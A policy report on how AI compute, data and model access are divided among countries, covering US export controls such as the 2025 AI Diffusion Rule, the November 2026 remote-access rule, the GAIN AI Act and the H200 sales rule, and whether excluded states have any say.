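# How access to AI chips, data and models is divided among states, and whether the excluded have a say

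## What is being shared out, and who holds it now?

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems at any given time. A handful of companies develop them, most of them in the United States and China. Developers need large numbers of specialised computer chips and a great deal of data to build a frontier model, and anyone else who wants to use it needs either the developer's consent or a copy of the model. The governments and companies that hold chips, data and models therefore have a large say in what people in other countries can do with AI. Some of their decisions are ordinary business, while others are government measures such as export controls, which are legal limits on what firms may send abroad.

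Model development is concentrated in the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea, which came third. The United States and China also account for almost all the computing used to train models, according to a chart by Dror Poleg with data up to August 2026.

### Compute, data and model access

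Compute is processing power, the work that specialised chips in data centres do when a developer trains an AI model or runs it. Training is the long calculation, sometimes lasting more than three months, in which a model takes shape from data. Running the model (specialists say "inference") is the much smaller calculation behind each answer. One party's use of compute does leave less for others, because a chip at work for one customer cannot do another's work at the same time, and the factories that make chips have limited capacity. US export policy reflects this. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, anyone who wants a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China must show that the sale will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to US customers. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, and much of what outsiders know about the distribution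 of chips comes from its estimates.)

A chip maker can refuse to sell, or its government can forbid the sale, but once the chips are in a foreign data centre neither can easily get them back. A cloud company has more control, because it keeps the chips, rents out their computing power over the internet and can end the service. Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that AI chips, unlike missiles, can be used by people who don't physically have them. For years US export rules mostly did not restrict this kind of remote use. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* explains that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department asserted a power to require licences for computing supplied from abroad as well.

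Data are the text, images, recordings and records that a model learns from. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Unlike a chip, a text does not wear out, and any number of developers can train on the same copy at once. Data are scarce because their holders can withhold them or charge for them. In May 2025, the New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon for training. Private collections may become more valuable, since developers will exhaust the stock of usable human text at some point between 2026 and 2032, according to one set of projections cited by Stanford HAI. But the quality of data matters as well as the volume. Olmo 3.1, a comparatively small model, matched far larger ones on several tests, mainly because its developers chose and cleaned their data better. Holders also have almost all their power over data before releasing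 them, because data are very hard to remove from a trained model.

Model access means being able to use a trained model. The most common arrangement is an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on machines that the developer owns or rents. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in this way, by Stanford HAI's count. The developer can close an account or stop serving a whole country, and the customers affected can then no longer use the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model and run them, so its maker cannot later withdraw it. Downloading a model takes nothing away from other users, but running it occupies chips that they could have used. A country with no compute of its own therefore has to rent some, even if the model is free.

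### From design to data centre

AI chips pass through several countries before anyone uses them. Nvidia, a US company, designs its chips but relies on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, including those of Nvidia's US rival AMD. Chip factories print the circuits with lithography machines, and the advanced machines that Washington has tried to keep out of China come from the Dutch firm ASML. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data quickly enough. The main makers of this memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Firms such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States then package and test the parts. Finally, a data-centre operator, very often a US cloud company, connects thousands of finished chips and secures the electricity to run them.

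The United States is strongest in design, Taiwan in fabrication, the Netherlands in lithography and South Korea in memory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain more finely, into 137 elements, and record which elements each country's companies supply and which come from its territory. The two lists can differ considerably. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain but Swiss territory only one, whereas Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnamese territory four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of position establishes government control by itself. For example, ASML is a Dutch company, but the United States has sought to stop it from supplying China, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

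China is building its own AI chip supply chain around Huawei, which designs the Ascend series. Epoch AI finds that, after official Nvidia exports paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed. But Huawei is still small globally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and possibly around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot obtain foreign memory chips.

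### Who has the compute

The most quoted figures on distribution come from a University of Oxford census. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, used the customer websites of nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, to record where each offered AI chips for rent at the end of 2024. A New York Times article, also carried by the NZ Herald, reported that only 32 countries had a computing hub with such chips, that more than 150 had none, and that US and Chinese companies operated over 90% of the data centres that other firms and institutions use for AI work. The paper itself gives 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. In 24 of them the hubs had chips suited to training models, while hubs in the other nine could only run models already trained. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only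 one in Africa.

The first headline number measures where hubs are located and counts them all equally, whatever their size. The second measures who operates them. US companies ran 87 of the 132 hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so US and Chinese companies together ran about 95%. But the researchers chose only companies from those three regions, so an Indian or Japanese operator could not have appeared in the results. The nine companies they chose represent roughly 70% of the world cloud market. The census covers only public cloud services, so it leaves out government supercomputers and the private clusters of large companies. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) still used the figure of 32 in June 2026, although it describes the end of 2024. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that worked with Oxford on the original research, now collects the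 same kind of data automatically and in finer detail.

The census does not measure how much computing each country has. By number of hubs, the United States (26) and China (22) look almost level. But Epoch AI, working from customs records and Chinese production data, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. China's share is low partly because its chips are less powerful on average. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter relaying the same research, reports that China received 18% of the chips by number. The US lead is also growing. The United States took about 78% of the capacity added in the first half of 2026, according to *How AI Is a Game of Chips and Electricity, Not Software*, a Hindi news report from ABP Live that puts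 India's share of the world total at 1.6%.

The Chinese figure is the least certain of these. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, advise treating data on Chinese AI computing clusters as lower bounds because so much of that infrastructure is hidden. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented chips in data centres abroad to provide about 24% of the computing capacity available to China at the end of 2026, with three-quarters of that share in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News. Rented chips make national totals harder to compare, because a chip in Malaysia used by a Chinese company counts as Malaysian by location, Chinese by use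 and quite possibly American by make.

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts each into "H100-equivalents" based on its top rated speed, which does not perfectly match performance on real tasks. Owners often rent their chips to other companies. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use, so even a leading AI company may depend on another firm for its compute.

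*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies are the operators of 18% of them, but those projects account for 48% of the total investment. The estimate is rough, because the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total and stopped collecting data in 2024. A government that wants its own AI capacity may find that a foreign-run data centre on its soil is subject to two governments' laws, since international law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad as well as whatever happens on its territory. Both the United States and China, for example, have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Which government prevails depends on enforcement power, existing agreements and how far the company cooperates.

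| What the figure measures | United States | China | All others | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud AI hubs, by location | 26 | 22 | 84 | end of 2024 | ITPro |
| Cloud AI hubs, by nationality of operator | 87 | 39 | 6 | end of 2024 | NZ Herald |
| Computing power supplied, by country where chips ended up | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | 2022 to mid-2026 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power, by owner | at least 71% | no figure | no figure | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
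| Data-centre investment outside the US, by operator | 48% | 5% | 47%, mostly unidentified | to autumn 2024 | Richardson and colleagues |

At the other end of the scale, Brookings puts Africa and Latin America together at 3% of global AI compute. According to Computer Weekly's *AI's next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*, Cassava, a company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, is installing 12,000 Nvidia chips in five African countries, and Nvidia had previously estimated that the whole continent had about 80. This is a large increase for Africa, but if each chip counts as one H100, it is less than a thousandth of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI reports for the world at the end of 2025. The world total is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about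 2.5 times a year.

### Use, control and a vote

A country's "access to AI" can mean any of three things. The first is use, which means that its people and firms can put AI to work. The second is control over the means of making AI, namely chips, data centres, data or models that no outsider can take away. The third is a vote, meaning a recognised part in deciding the rules for others' access.

A country can have one of these without the rest. Use is spreading fastest. Yadav (2026) observes in *Global AI* that the largest and fastest-growing groups of users of frontier systems are now in countries such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, even as research, chips and investment accumulate elsewhere. Microsoft figures cited by Brookings show that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used AI tools in late 2025, compared with 14.1% in the global South, but this gap is far smaller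 than the one in compute. The Kenyan start-up Qhala is building a language model for African languages on rented machines outside Africa. The NZ Herald reports that its staff cram their work into the morning, while most American programmers are asleep, because the connection is faster then. Taiwan, by contrast, makes nearly all the leading chips but has no seat at the United Nations. Brookings reports that fewer than a tenth of the world's frameworks for governing AI come from the global South, whose governments it describes as "rule-takers".

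An affected party is a state, community or person whose important interests an allocation changes, whether or not anyone consulted them. An excluded state is one bound or affected by an allocation it had no part in deciding. Excluded states need not be poor or technically backward. The US rule of November 2026 places extra licence requirements on advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and Singapore, which is a rich country and a centre of the data-centre trade. None of the five had a formal vote on the rule.

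The two terms also differ below the level of the state, because a government may not speak for everyone it governs. In New Zealand, for example, some Māori have declined to join projects that would add under-represented languages to AI systems, Brookings reports, because they do not trust technology companies' commercial use of indigenous knowledge. They are drawing up their own framework for governing their data, with the government as a partner rather than their representative.

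## How has the United States limited the number of chips each country can buy?

The United States has only once limited how many AI chips each country could buy, in a January 2025 rule that it never enforced. Since then it has relied on permits and on deals with individual governments, so the number of chips a country can get depends largely on how US officials decide each application.

The first controls, in October 2022, targeted China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, wanted to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from China's military and intelligence services. In October 2023 it extended the controls to more countries of concern, and to companies anywhere with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. By the end of 2024 it was also worried about large numbers of chips going to all other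 countries.

### The country caps of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. Buyers from 18 partners generally needed no licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on. The partners were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bureau chose them because their governments took measures against diversion (the passing of chips to forbidden users) and because it expected their firms to use AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies. The bureau would continue to refuse almost every application to send chips to China, Macau, Russia, Iran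 and the other arms-embargoed countries. All remaining countries, from India and Brazil to Poland and Singapore, formed a middle group that was subject to the caps.

The bureau expressed the caps in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Dividing any TPP limit by 15,800 gives the limit in H100s.

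| Limit | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 rule: small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| 2025 rule: country cap for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| 2025 rule: country cap with security assurances from the government | up to 1.58 billion | up to 100,000 |
| 2025 rule: approved national firm, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
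| 2025 rule: approved national firm, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |
| 2026 rule: computing power for companies from arms-embargoed countries before a licence is needed | 12 million | about 760 |

The rule published in the Federal Register set the country cap at 790 million TPP in total over the three years. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The bureau would normally have approved licences up to the cap and would have refused them beyond it. Small orders, such as a university buying a few hundred chips, needed no licence and so would not have counted towards the cap.

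A larger buyer in the middle group could avoid the country cap by becoming an approved firm, which meant accepting strict security conditions and an intensive review. One of the two kinds of approval, national approval, was open to companies from any country not under an arms embargo and gave each company its own allowance in each country where it operated. The bureau set these allowances to keep a firm's computing cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

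Universal approval, open only to companies from the United States and the 18 partners, let a firm build data centres almost anywhere under a single authorisation. In exchange, the firm had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and could place no more than 7% in any other country. A US firm also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US cloud company with chips equal to a million H100s could therefore have put up to 250,000 of them in the middle group as a whole, including up to 70,000 in a single country such as Brazil.

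According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips sent to approved firms would not have counted against a country's cap. Brazil could therefore have hosted far more than 50,000 H100s, but foreign companies might have owned most of them. The caps limited a country's control over compute much more than its people's use of AI. The rule also placed no new restriction on using American models over the internet.

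### The case for the caps, and who heard the case against

The bureau's security argument began with the possible misuse of advanced models. US intelligence agencies expected these models to help with military planning, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and to make it easier for non-experts to develop chemical and biological weapons. Training them takes large clusters of chips, which are easier to control than software because they are physical objects. The bureau pointed to Chinese companies that had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and argued that some risk of theft or diversion remained even in allied countries. Later evidence supports the concern about diversion. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would have filled about 13 country caps.

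The rule also had a commercial and strategic aim. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that the world's AI run "on American rails". This aim helps explain why the rule favoured US cloud companies abroad, which the risk of diversion alone would not fully justify.

Several of the Semiconductor Industry Association's (2025) objections to the caps are sound, although its members earn nearly all of the US chip industry's revenue and had an interest in fewer restrictions. India and Luxembourg would have had the same cap, which works out to one H100 for about every 29,000 Indians and one for every 14 Luxembourgers. Companies would have had a reason to apply early and for more than they needed, since a single large cloud firm could use up a country's allowance and shut out its competitors. The caps would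 also have stayed fixed for three years in a fast-growing market. The association warned that customers who could not buy American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers, even if their products were worse.

The association also complained that more than twenty NATO allies were in the middle group. The published list puts only 19 of the alliance's 32 members there, along with 17 of the 27 members of the European Union.

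None of these countries had a formal part in drafting the rule, and the chip industry says it was not formally consulted either. The bureau says it worked for a year with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and with the intelligence agencies. US law exempts export controls from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first. The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. Companies had to begin complying with most of it by 15 May, which was also the deadline for public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 comments.

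The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the two said they had already shared their concerns with the Biden administration, and they called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Some EU members were still left off the partner list. In *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the ministers warned of artificial divisions in the EU's single market. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, raised the possibility that middle-group countries would have to import the most advanced models instead of building their own.

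### From caps to deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the new Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) first cites harm to American innovation and the burden on companies, then damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to "second-tier status". This last objection is close to what the Europeans had complained about.

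The objections of affected governments probably helped bring about the reversal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the later rule, notes that the reversal came amid protests from industry and from US partners. But the Biden administration had heard from the Commission and gone ahead anyway. The reversal followed a change of president, and US chip companies wanted it too, so it is hard to say how much the foreign protests would have achieved on their own.

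Even after the announcement, the text of the rule stayed on the books for another 18 months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's chief auditor in November 2025 to decide whether the press release itself legally counted as a rule. Older controls remained in force. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that the bureau had to remind exporters in May 2026 that a company headquartered in China still needed a licence for advanced chips, even if it took delivery elsewhere.

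The administration negotiated with individual buyers instead of setting caps. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day his officials dropped the rule, and he went on to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that week. Both countries had been in the middle group and had needed licences since 2023. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to US companies with data centres there. That annual limit would have been at least ten times what the rule had allowed a country over three years. The White House announced that the UAE had in turn agreed to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

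The United States gave actual permission later, and for fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 has at least twice the computing power of an H100, so each company could still buy more computing power than the 2025 cap allowed for an entire country.

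The two Gulf governments had more influence over their own access than any government had over the Diffusion Rule, because they could offer money, energy and land. A country without these has much less to bargain with, but under the caps it could at least have bought up to 50,000 H100s on the same terms as everyone else.

### The draft of early 2026

The Commerce Department had promised a simpler replacement for the Diffusion Rule. On 26 February 2026, it sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The public never had an official text to comment on. Most of what outsiders know about the draft comes from journalists who saw it or spoke to people who had.

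According to the reports, the draft had no fixed groups of countries, and its requirements rose with the size of the order. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a relatively simple review, with some exemptions, according to TrendForce, a market research firm that summarised Bloomberg's reporting. If a single company had more than 200,000 in one country, that country's government would have had to take part in the approval process. Few projects are that big, though TrendForce mentions that Nscale, a British company, was planning to supply about that many.

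For these largest projects, Washington would have required either investment in US data centres or security guarantees, according to Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters. According to TrendForce's summary of Bloomberg's report, host countries would have had to provide both, and only allies could have qualified. The draft did not specify how large the "matching" investment in American AI infrastructure had to be. Under either account, it would have turned the bargain with the UAE into a general policy.

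The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after submitting it, and gave no reason. Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) adds only that the review by other agencies had ended. A US official told Freifeld that the text "was always a draft and remains a draft". Foreign governments could read about the plan in the press for about a week before the department withdrew it. They may have complained in that time, but there is no public evidence that complaints led to the withdrawal.

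Three days later the same department launched the American AI Exports Program, which carries out an executive order of July 2025 and promotes sales instead of restricting them. Groups of US companies put together "full-stack" packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government helps to sell them abroad. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai regard the programme and the withdrawn draft as separate but parallel initiatives. The distinction matters to buyers because a package with official backing still needs an export licence where one is required.

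### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The next rule was based on who uses a chip. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains that until then, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could rent time on them in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

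Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s (at 15,800 TPP each, the figure is 759). Linked data centres count as one, so a Thai company that rented 400 H100s at each of two linked sites to the same Chinese developer would exceed the threshold.

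The threshold is low. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that the 2025 rule's small-order exemption let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence. The two limits are comparable only in size, because companies from arms-embargoed countries could never use the exemption.

Data centres outside the United States must find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and whether a customer from a permitted country is training models for a Chinese company. If a data centre cannot or will not share this information, the supplier must presume that the sale is forbidden unless it can resolve the doubt. According to the National Law Review (2026), chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule when a data centre changes how it uses them, and the bureau treats such a change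 as a new transfer that needs permission. Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

The list of restricted countries comes from arms embargoes and has little to do with AI. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 of them besides Macau, including Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. A company from one of these countries that rented 760 H100s would face the same restriction as a Chinese AI developer, though this is unlikely to happen soon.

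A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. It has set no quotas and will judge each application on US security interests, the country's own export controls and its cooperation with US enforcement. Recipients headquartered in the United States need no licence if their suppliers file monthly reports. A US cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The Commerce Secretary may add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

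The security case for this rule is more direct than the case for the caps, because the Institute for Progress expected much of China's computing capacity to come from chips rented abroad. US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, of passing some of them to China, which the company denies. Critics question the method more than the aim. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States. WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the legal authority for the whole rule. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, and had asked Congress for a law to change that, which Congress has not passed. Washington was also letting Nvidia sell some H200 chips directly to China under licence, so the goal can't have been to deny China all good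 chips.

The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who said they had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. WilmerHale takes the announcement's wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

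It is less clear what the affected governments could do beforehand. An earlier press report included Norway and South Africa among the countries needing licences, but neither is in the final version. Either someone had the list shortened or the report was wrong. In 2025, Norway had been one of the 18 favoured partners, while all five countries in the final version had been in the middle group. The week before the release, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Whatever the minister's reasons, this supervision could help Malaysia when the bureau reviews applications. The Commerce Department has warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, with import restrictions among the possible penalties.

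The November rule also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and caps. Governments and companies can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

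## Who is served first when chips are short?

An export licence allows a foreign buyer to receive chips, but the buyer may still have to wait if chip makers have more orders than they can fill. A first-claim rule requires sellers to meet one party's demand before supplying anyone else. Some US senators have been trying since 2025 to write such a rule for American buyers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a narrower one for sales to China. Otherwise, a buyer's place in the queue depends mostly on contracts and money.

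### The GAIN AI Act

In September 2025, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. It would have required chip makers to offer certain chips to Americans before selling them abroad. Press reports disagreed about which foreign buyers Americans would have priority over. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* included all foreign buyers, even those in allied countries, while Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) mentioned only those in China and other adversaries.

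The legal text supports the narrower reading. The Congressional Record (2025) prints the amendment that Banks and Warren filed on 2 September, in which first refusal applied only to sales to arms-embargoed countries and "countries of concern". The second term meant any country that the US Director of National Intelligence believed was hosting, or intended to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. Djibouti, where China has a naval base, might well have qualified.

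The confusion probably arose because the same amendment contained two much broader passages. One required a licence to send advanced chips to any country outside three groups already listed in the export regulations. The other, which named no countries, was a non-binding opinion that the United States should deny licences for the most powerful chips, including any with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An H100 has more than three times that TPP. A company in Kenya, which is in none of the three groups, would therefore have needed a licence and might have feared a refusal. But unless US intelligence had labelled Kenya a country of concern, no American could have claimed the company's chips.

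The senators and four colleagues introduced a revised version as a separate bill in November. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) drops the worldwide licence and takes its countries of concern from existing lists of embargoed and terrorism-supporting states, plus Hong Kong and Macau. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counts about two dozen countries of concern. The bill also covers companies that are headquartered or have a parent company in one of these places, wherever the chips are going. Neither version gives Americans first refusal over chips bound for Germany or India.

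Under the November bill, a seller has to post a public notice and allow Americans at least 15 business days to ask for the chips. An American who asks for some or all of them goes ahead of the foreign buyer, but must take real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. The seller also has to certify that:

- it has no backlog of American orders for the same chip or a comparable one;
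- it cannot reasonably foresee that the export will cause such a backlog, or reduce production capacity for Americans, in the next 12 months;
- it is not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

The Commerce Department must refuse any application that comes without these certifications.

In a shortage, the backlog condition would matter more than the right of first refusal. One overdue American order for a comparable chip would be enough to block the export, even if no American wanted the particular chips on offer. If Americans already had everything they had ordered, first refusal would mainly delay the foreign buyer by a few weeks. But the definition of a backlog has a gap, because an order counts only if the seller can't fill it within standard lead times. If the standard wait is six months, an American who has waited five has no claim under this condition.

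The September amendment named small businesses, start-ups and universities among the Americans it was meant to help. But the November bill forbids officials to choose between Americans who want the same chips. A university would be served before a Chinese company but would still have to compete with Microsoft, which supported the act. The bill would also let large US cloud companies equip their own data centres in most other countries without the licences that current rules require, provided they meet security conditions and keep at least half their computing power in the United States.

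The Senate passed its annual defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025 (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2025, *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process*). The House had left the act out of its version. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already urged Republican senators to drop it. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the administration wanted to flood world markets with American chips and had recently made deals on chip sales to China. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association also opposed the act. By early December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) had reported that the final defence bill would not include the act, which never became law.

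Some critics compared the act with the Diffusion Rule. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that it would "resurrect key features" of that rule. The comparison fits the worldwide licence in the September amendment fairly well but the November bill badly, because the bill sets no country caps and lets an American take over a foreigner's order, which the rule never allowed.

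### The H200 rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved customers in China buy Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but it would now consider each application on its merits if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory speed was under a set limit. The change applied only to buyers located in China and Macau, so other arms-embargoed countries, such as Haiti, stayed under the presumption of refusal.

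The exporter must certify that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any US customer's order for use in the United States. This covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, not only the model going to China. As in the GAIN bill, however, the test allows for "normal lead times". The rule also protects factory capacity, but only for making similar or better chips for users in the United States.

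There is a ceiling on quantity as well. The introduction to the rule describes it loosely, as 50% of the "total product shipped" to US customers. The binding text is more exact:

- It compares total TPP, and it compares like with like, so H200s sent to China count against H200s sent to US customers. Within a single model, TPP and the number of chips give the same percentage.
- It counts US shipments from the day the model first went on sale to US customers until the day of the application. It is therefore a running total and not an annual quota.
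- It counts only chips for use in the United States, which leaves out those that American companies install in data centres abroad.

If Nvidia had delivered 800,000 H200s for use in the United States since the chip's launch, it could send up to 400,000 to China in all, a third of the two countries' combined total. The ceiling is highest for a model that has sold well for a long time, and stops rising once American customers move to newer chips. A model made only for the Chinese market would have no allowance, because it would have no US shipments to count.

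*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, says the H200 rule adopted the core principles of the GAIN AI Act. This is true of the conditions on delay and factory capacity, but the rule doesn't require sellers to advertise the chips or offer them to Americans first. The GAIN bill also protected American buyers wherever they planned to use their chips, while the rule protects only orders for use inside the United States. A US cloud company ordering chips for a data centre in Norway would have had priority over a Chinese buyer under the bill, but has none under the rule.

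Nvidia told investors in November 2026 that it had stopped selling H200s under licence, so the ceiling has little effect at the moment. Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to add Banks's next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, to this year's defence package. Congress has yet to pass the package. The bill would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, out of China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

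For less powerful chips, an earlier text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, moves the duty to certify from the seller to the government. Thirty days before approving a licence, the Commerce Department would have to assure Congress that the sale would not make chips, or parts such as high-bandwidth memory, less available to Americans. It would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the US advantage over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. This second condition is stricter than giving Americans first claim on chips, because chip makers can fill every American order and still have some left for others, but any large sale to China narrows the American lead at least a little.

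### Do US buyers face a shortage?

Both rules rest on the idea that foreign sales can leave Americans waiting for chips. The September amendment asserted that demand for advanced chips far exceeded supply and that Americans were waiting "many months, if not longer", but gave no figures. *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* also pointed to long waits and argued that small firms should not have to queue behind China's technology giants.

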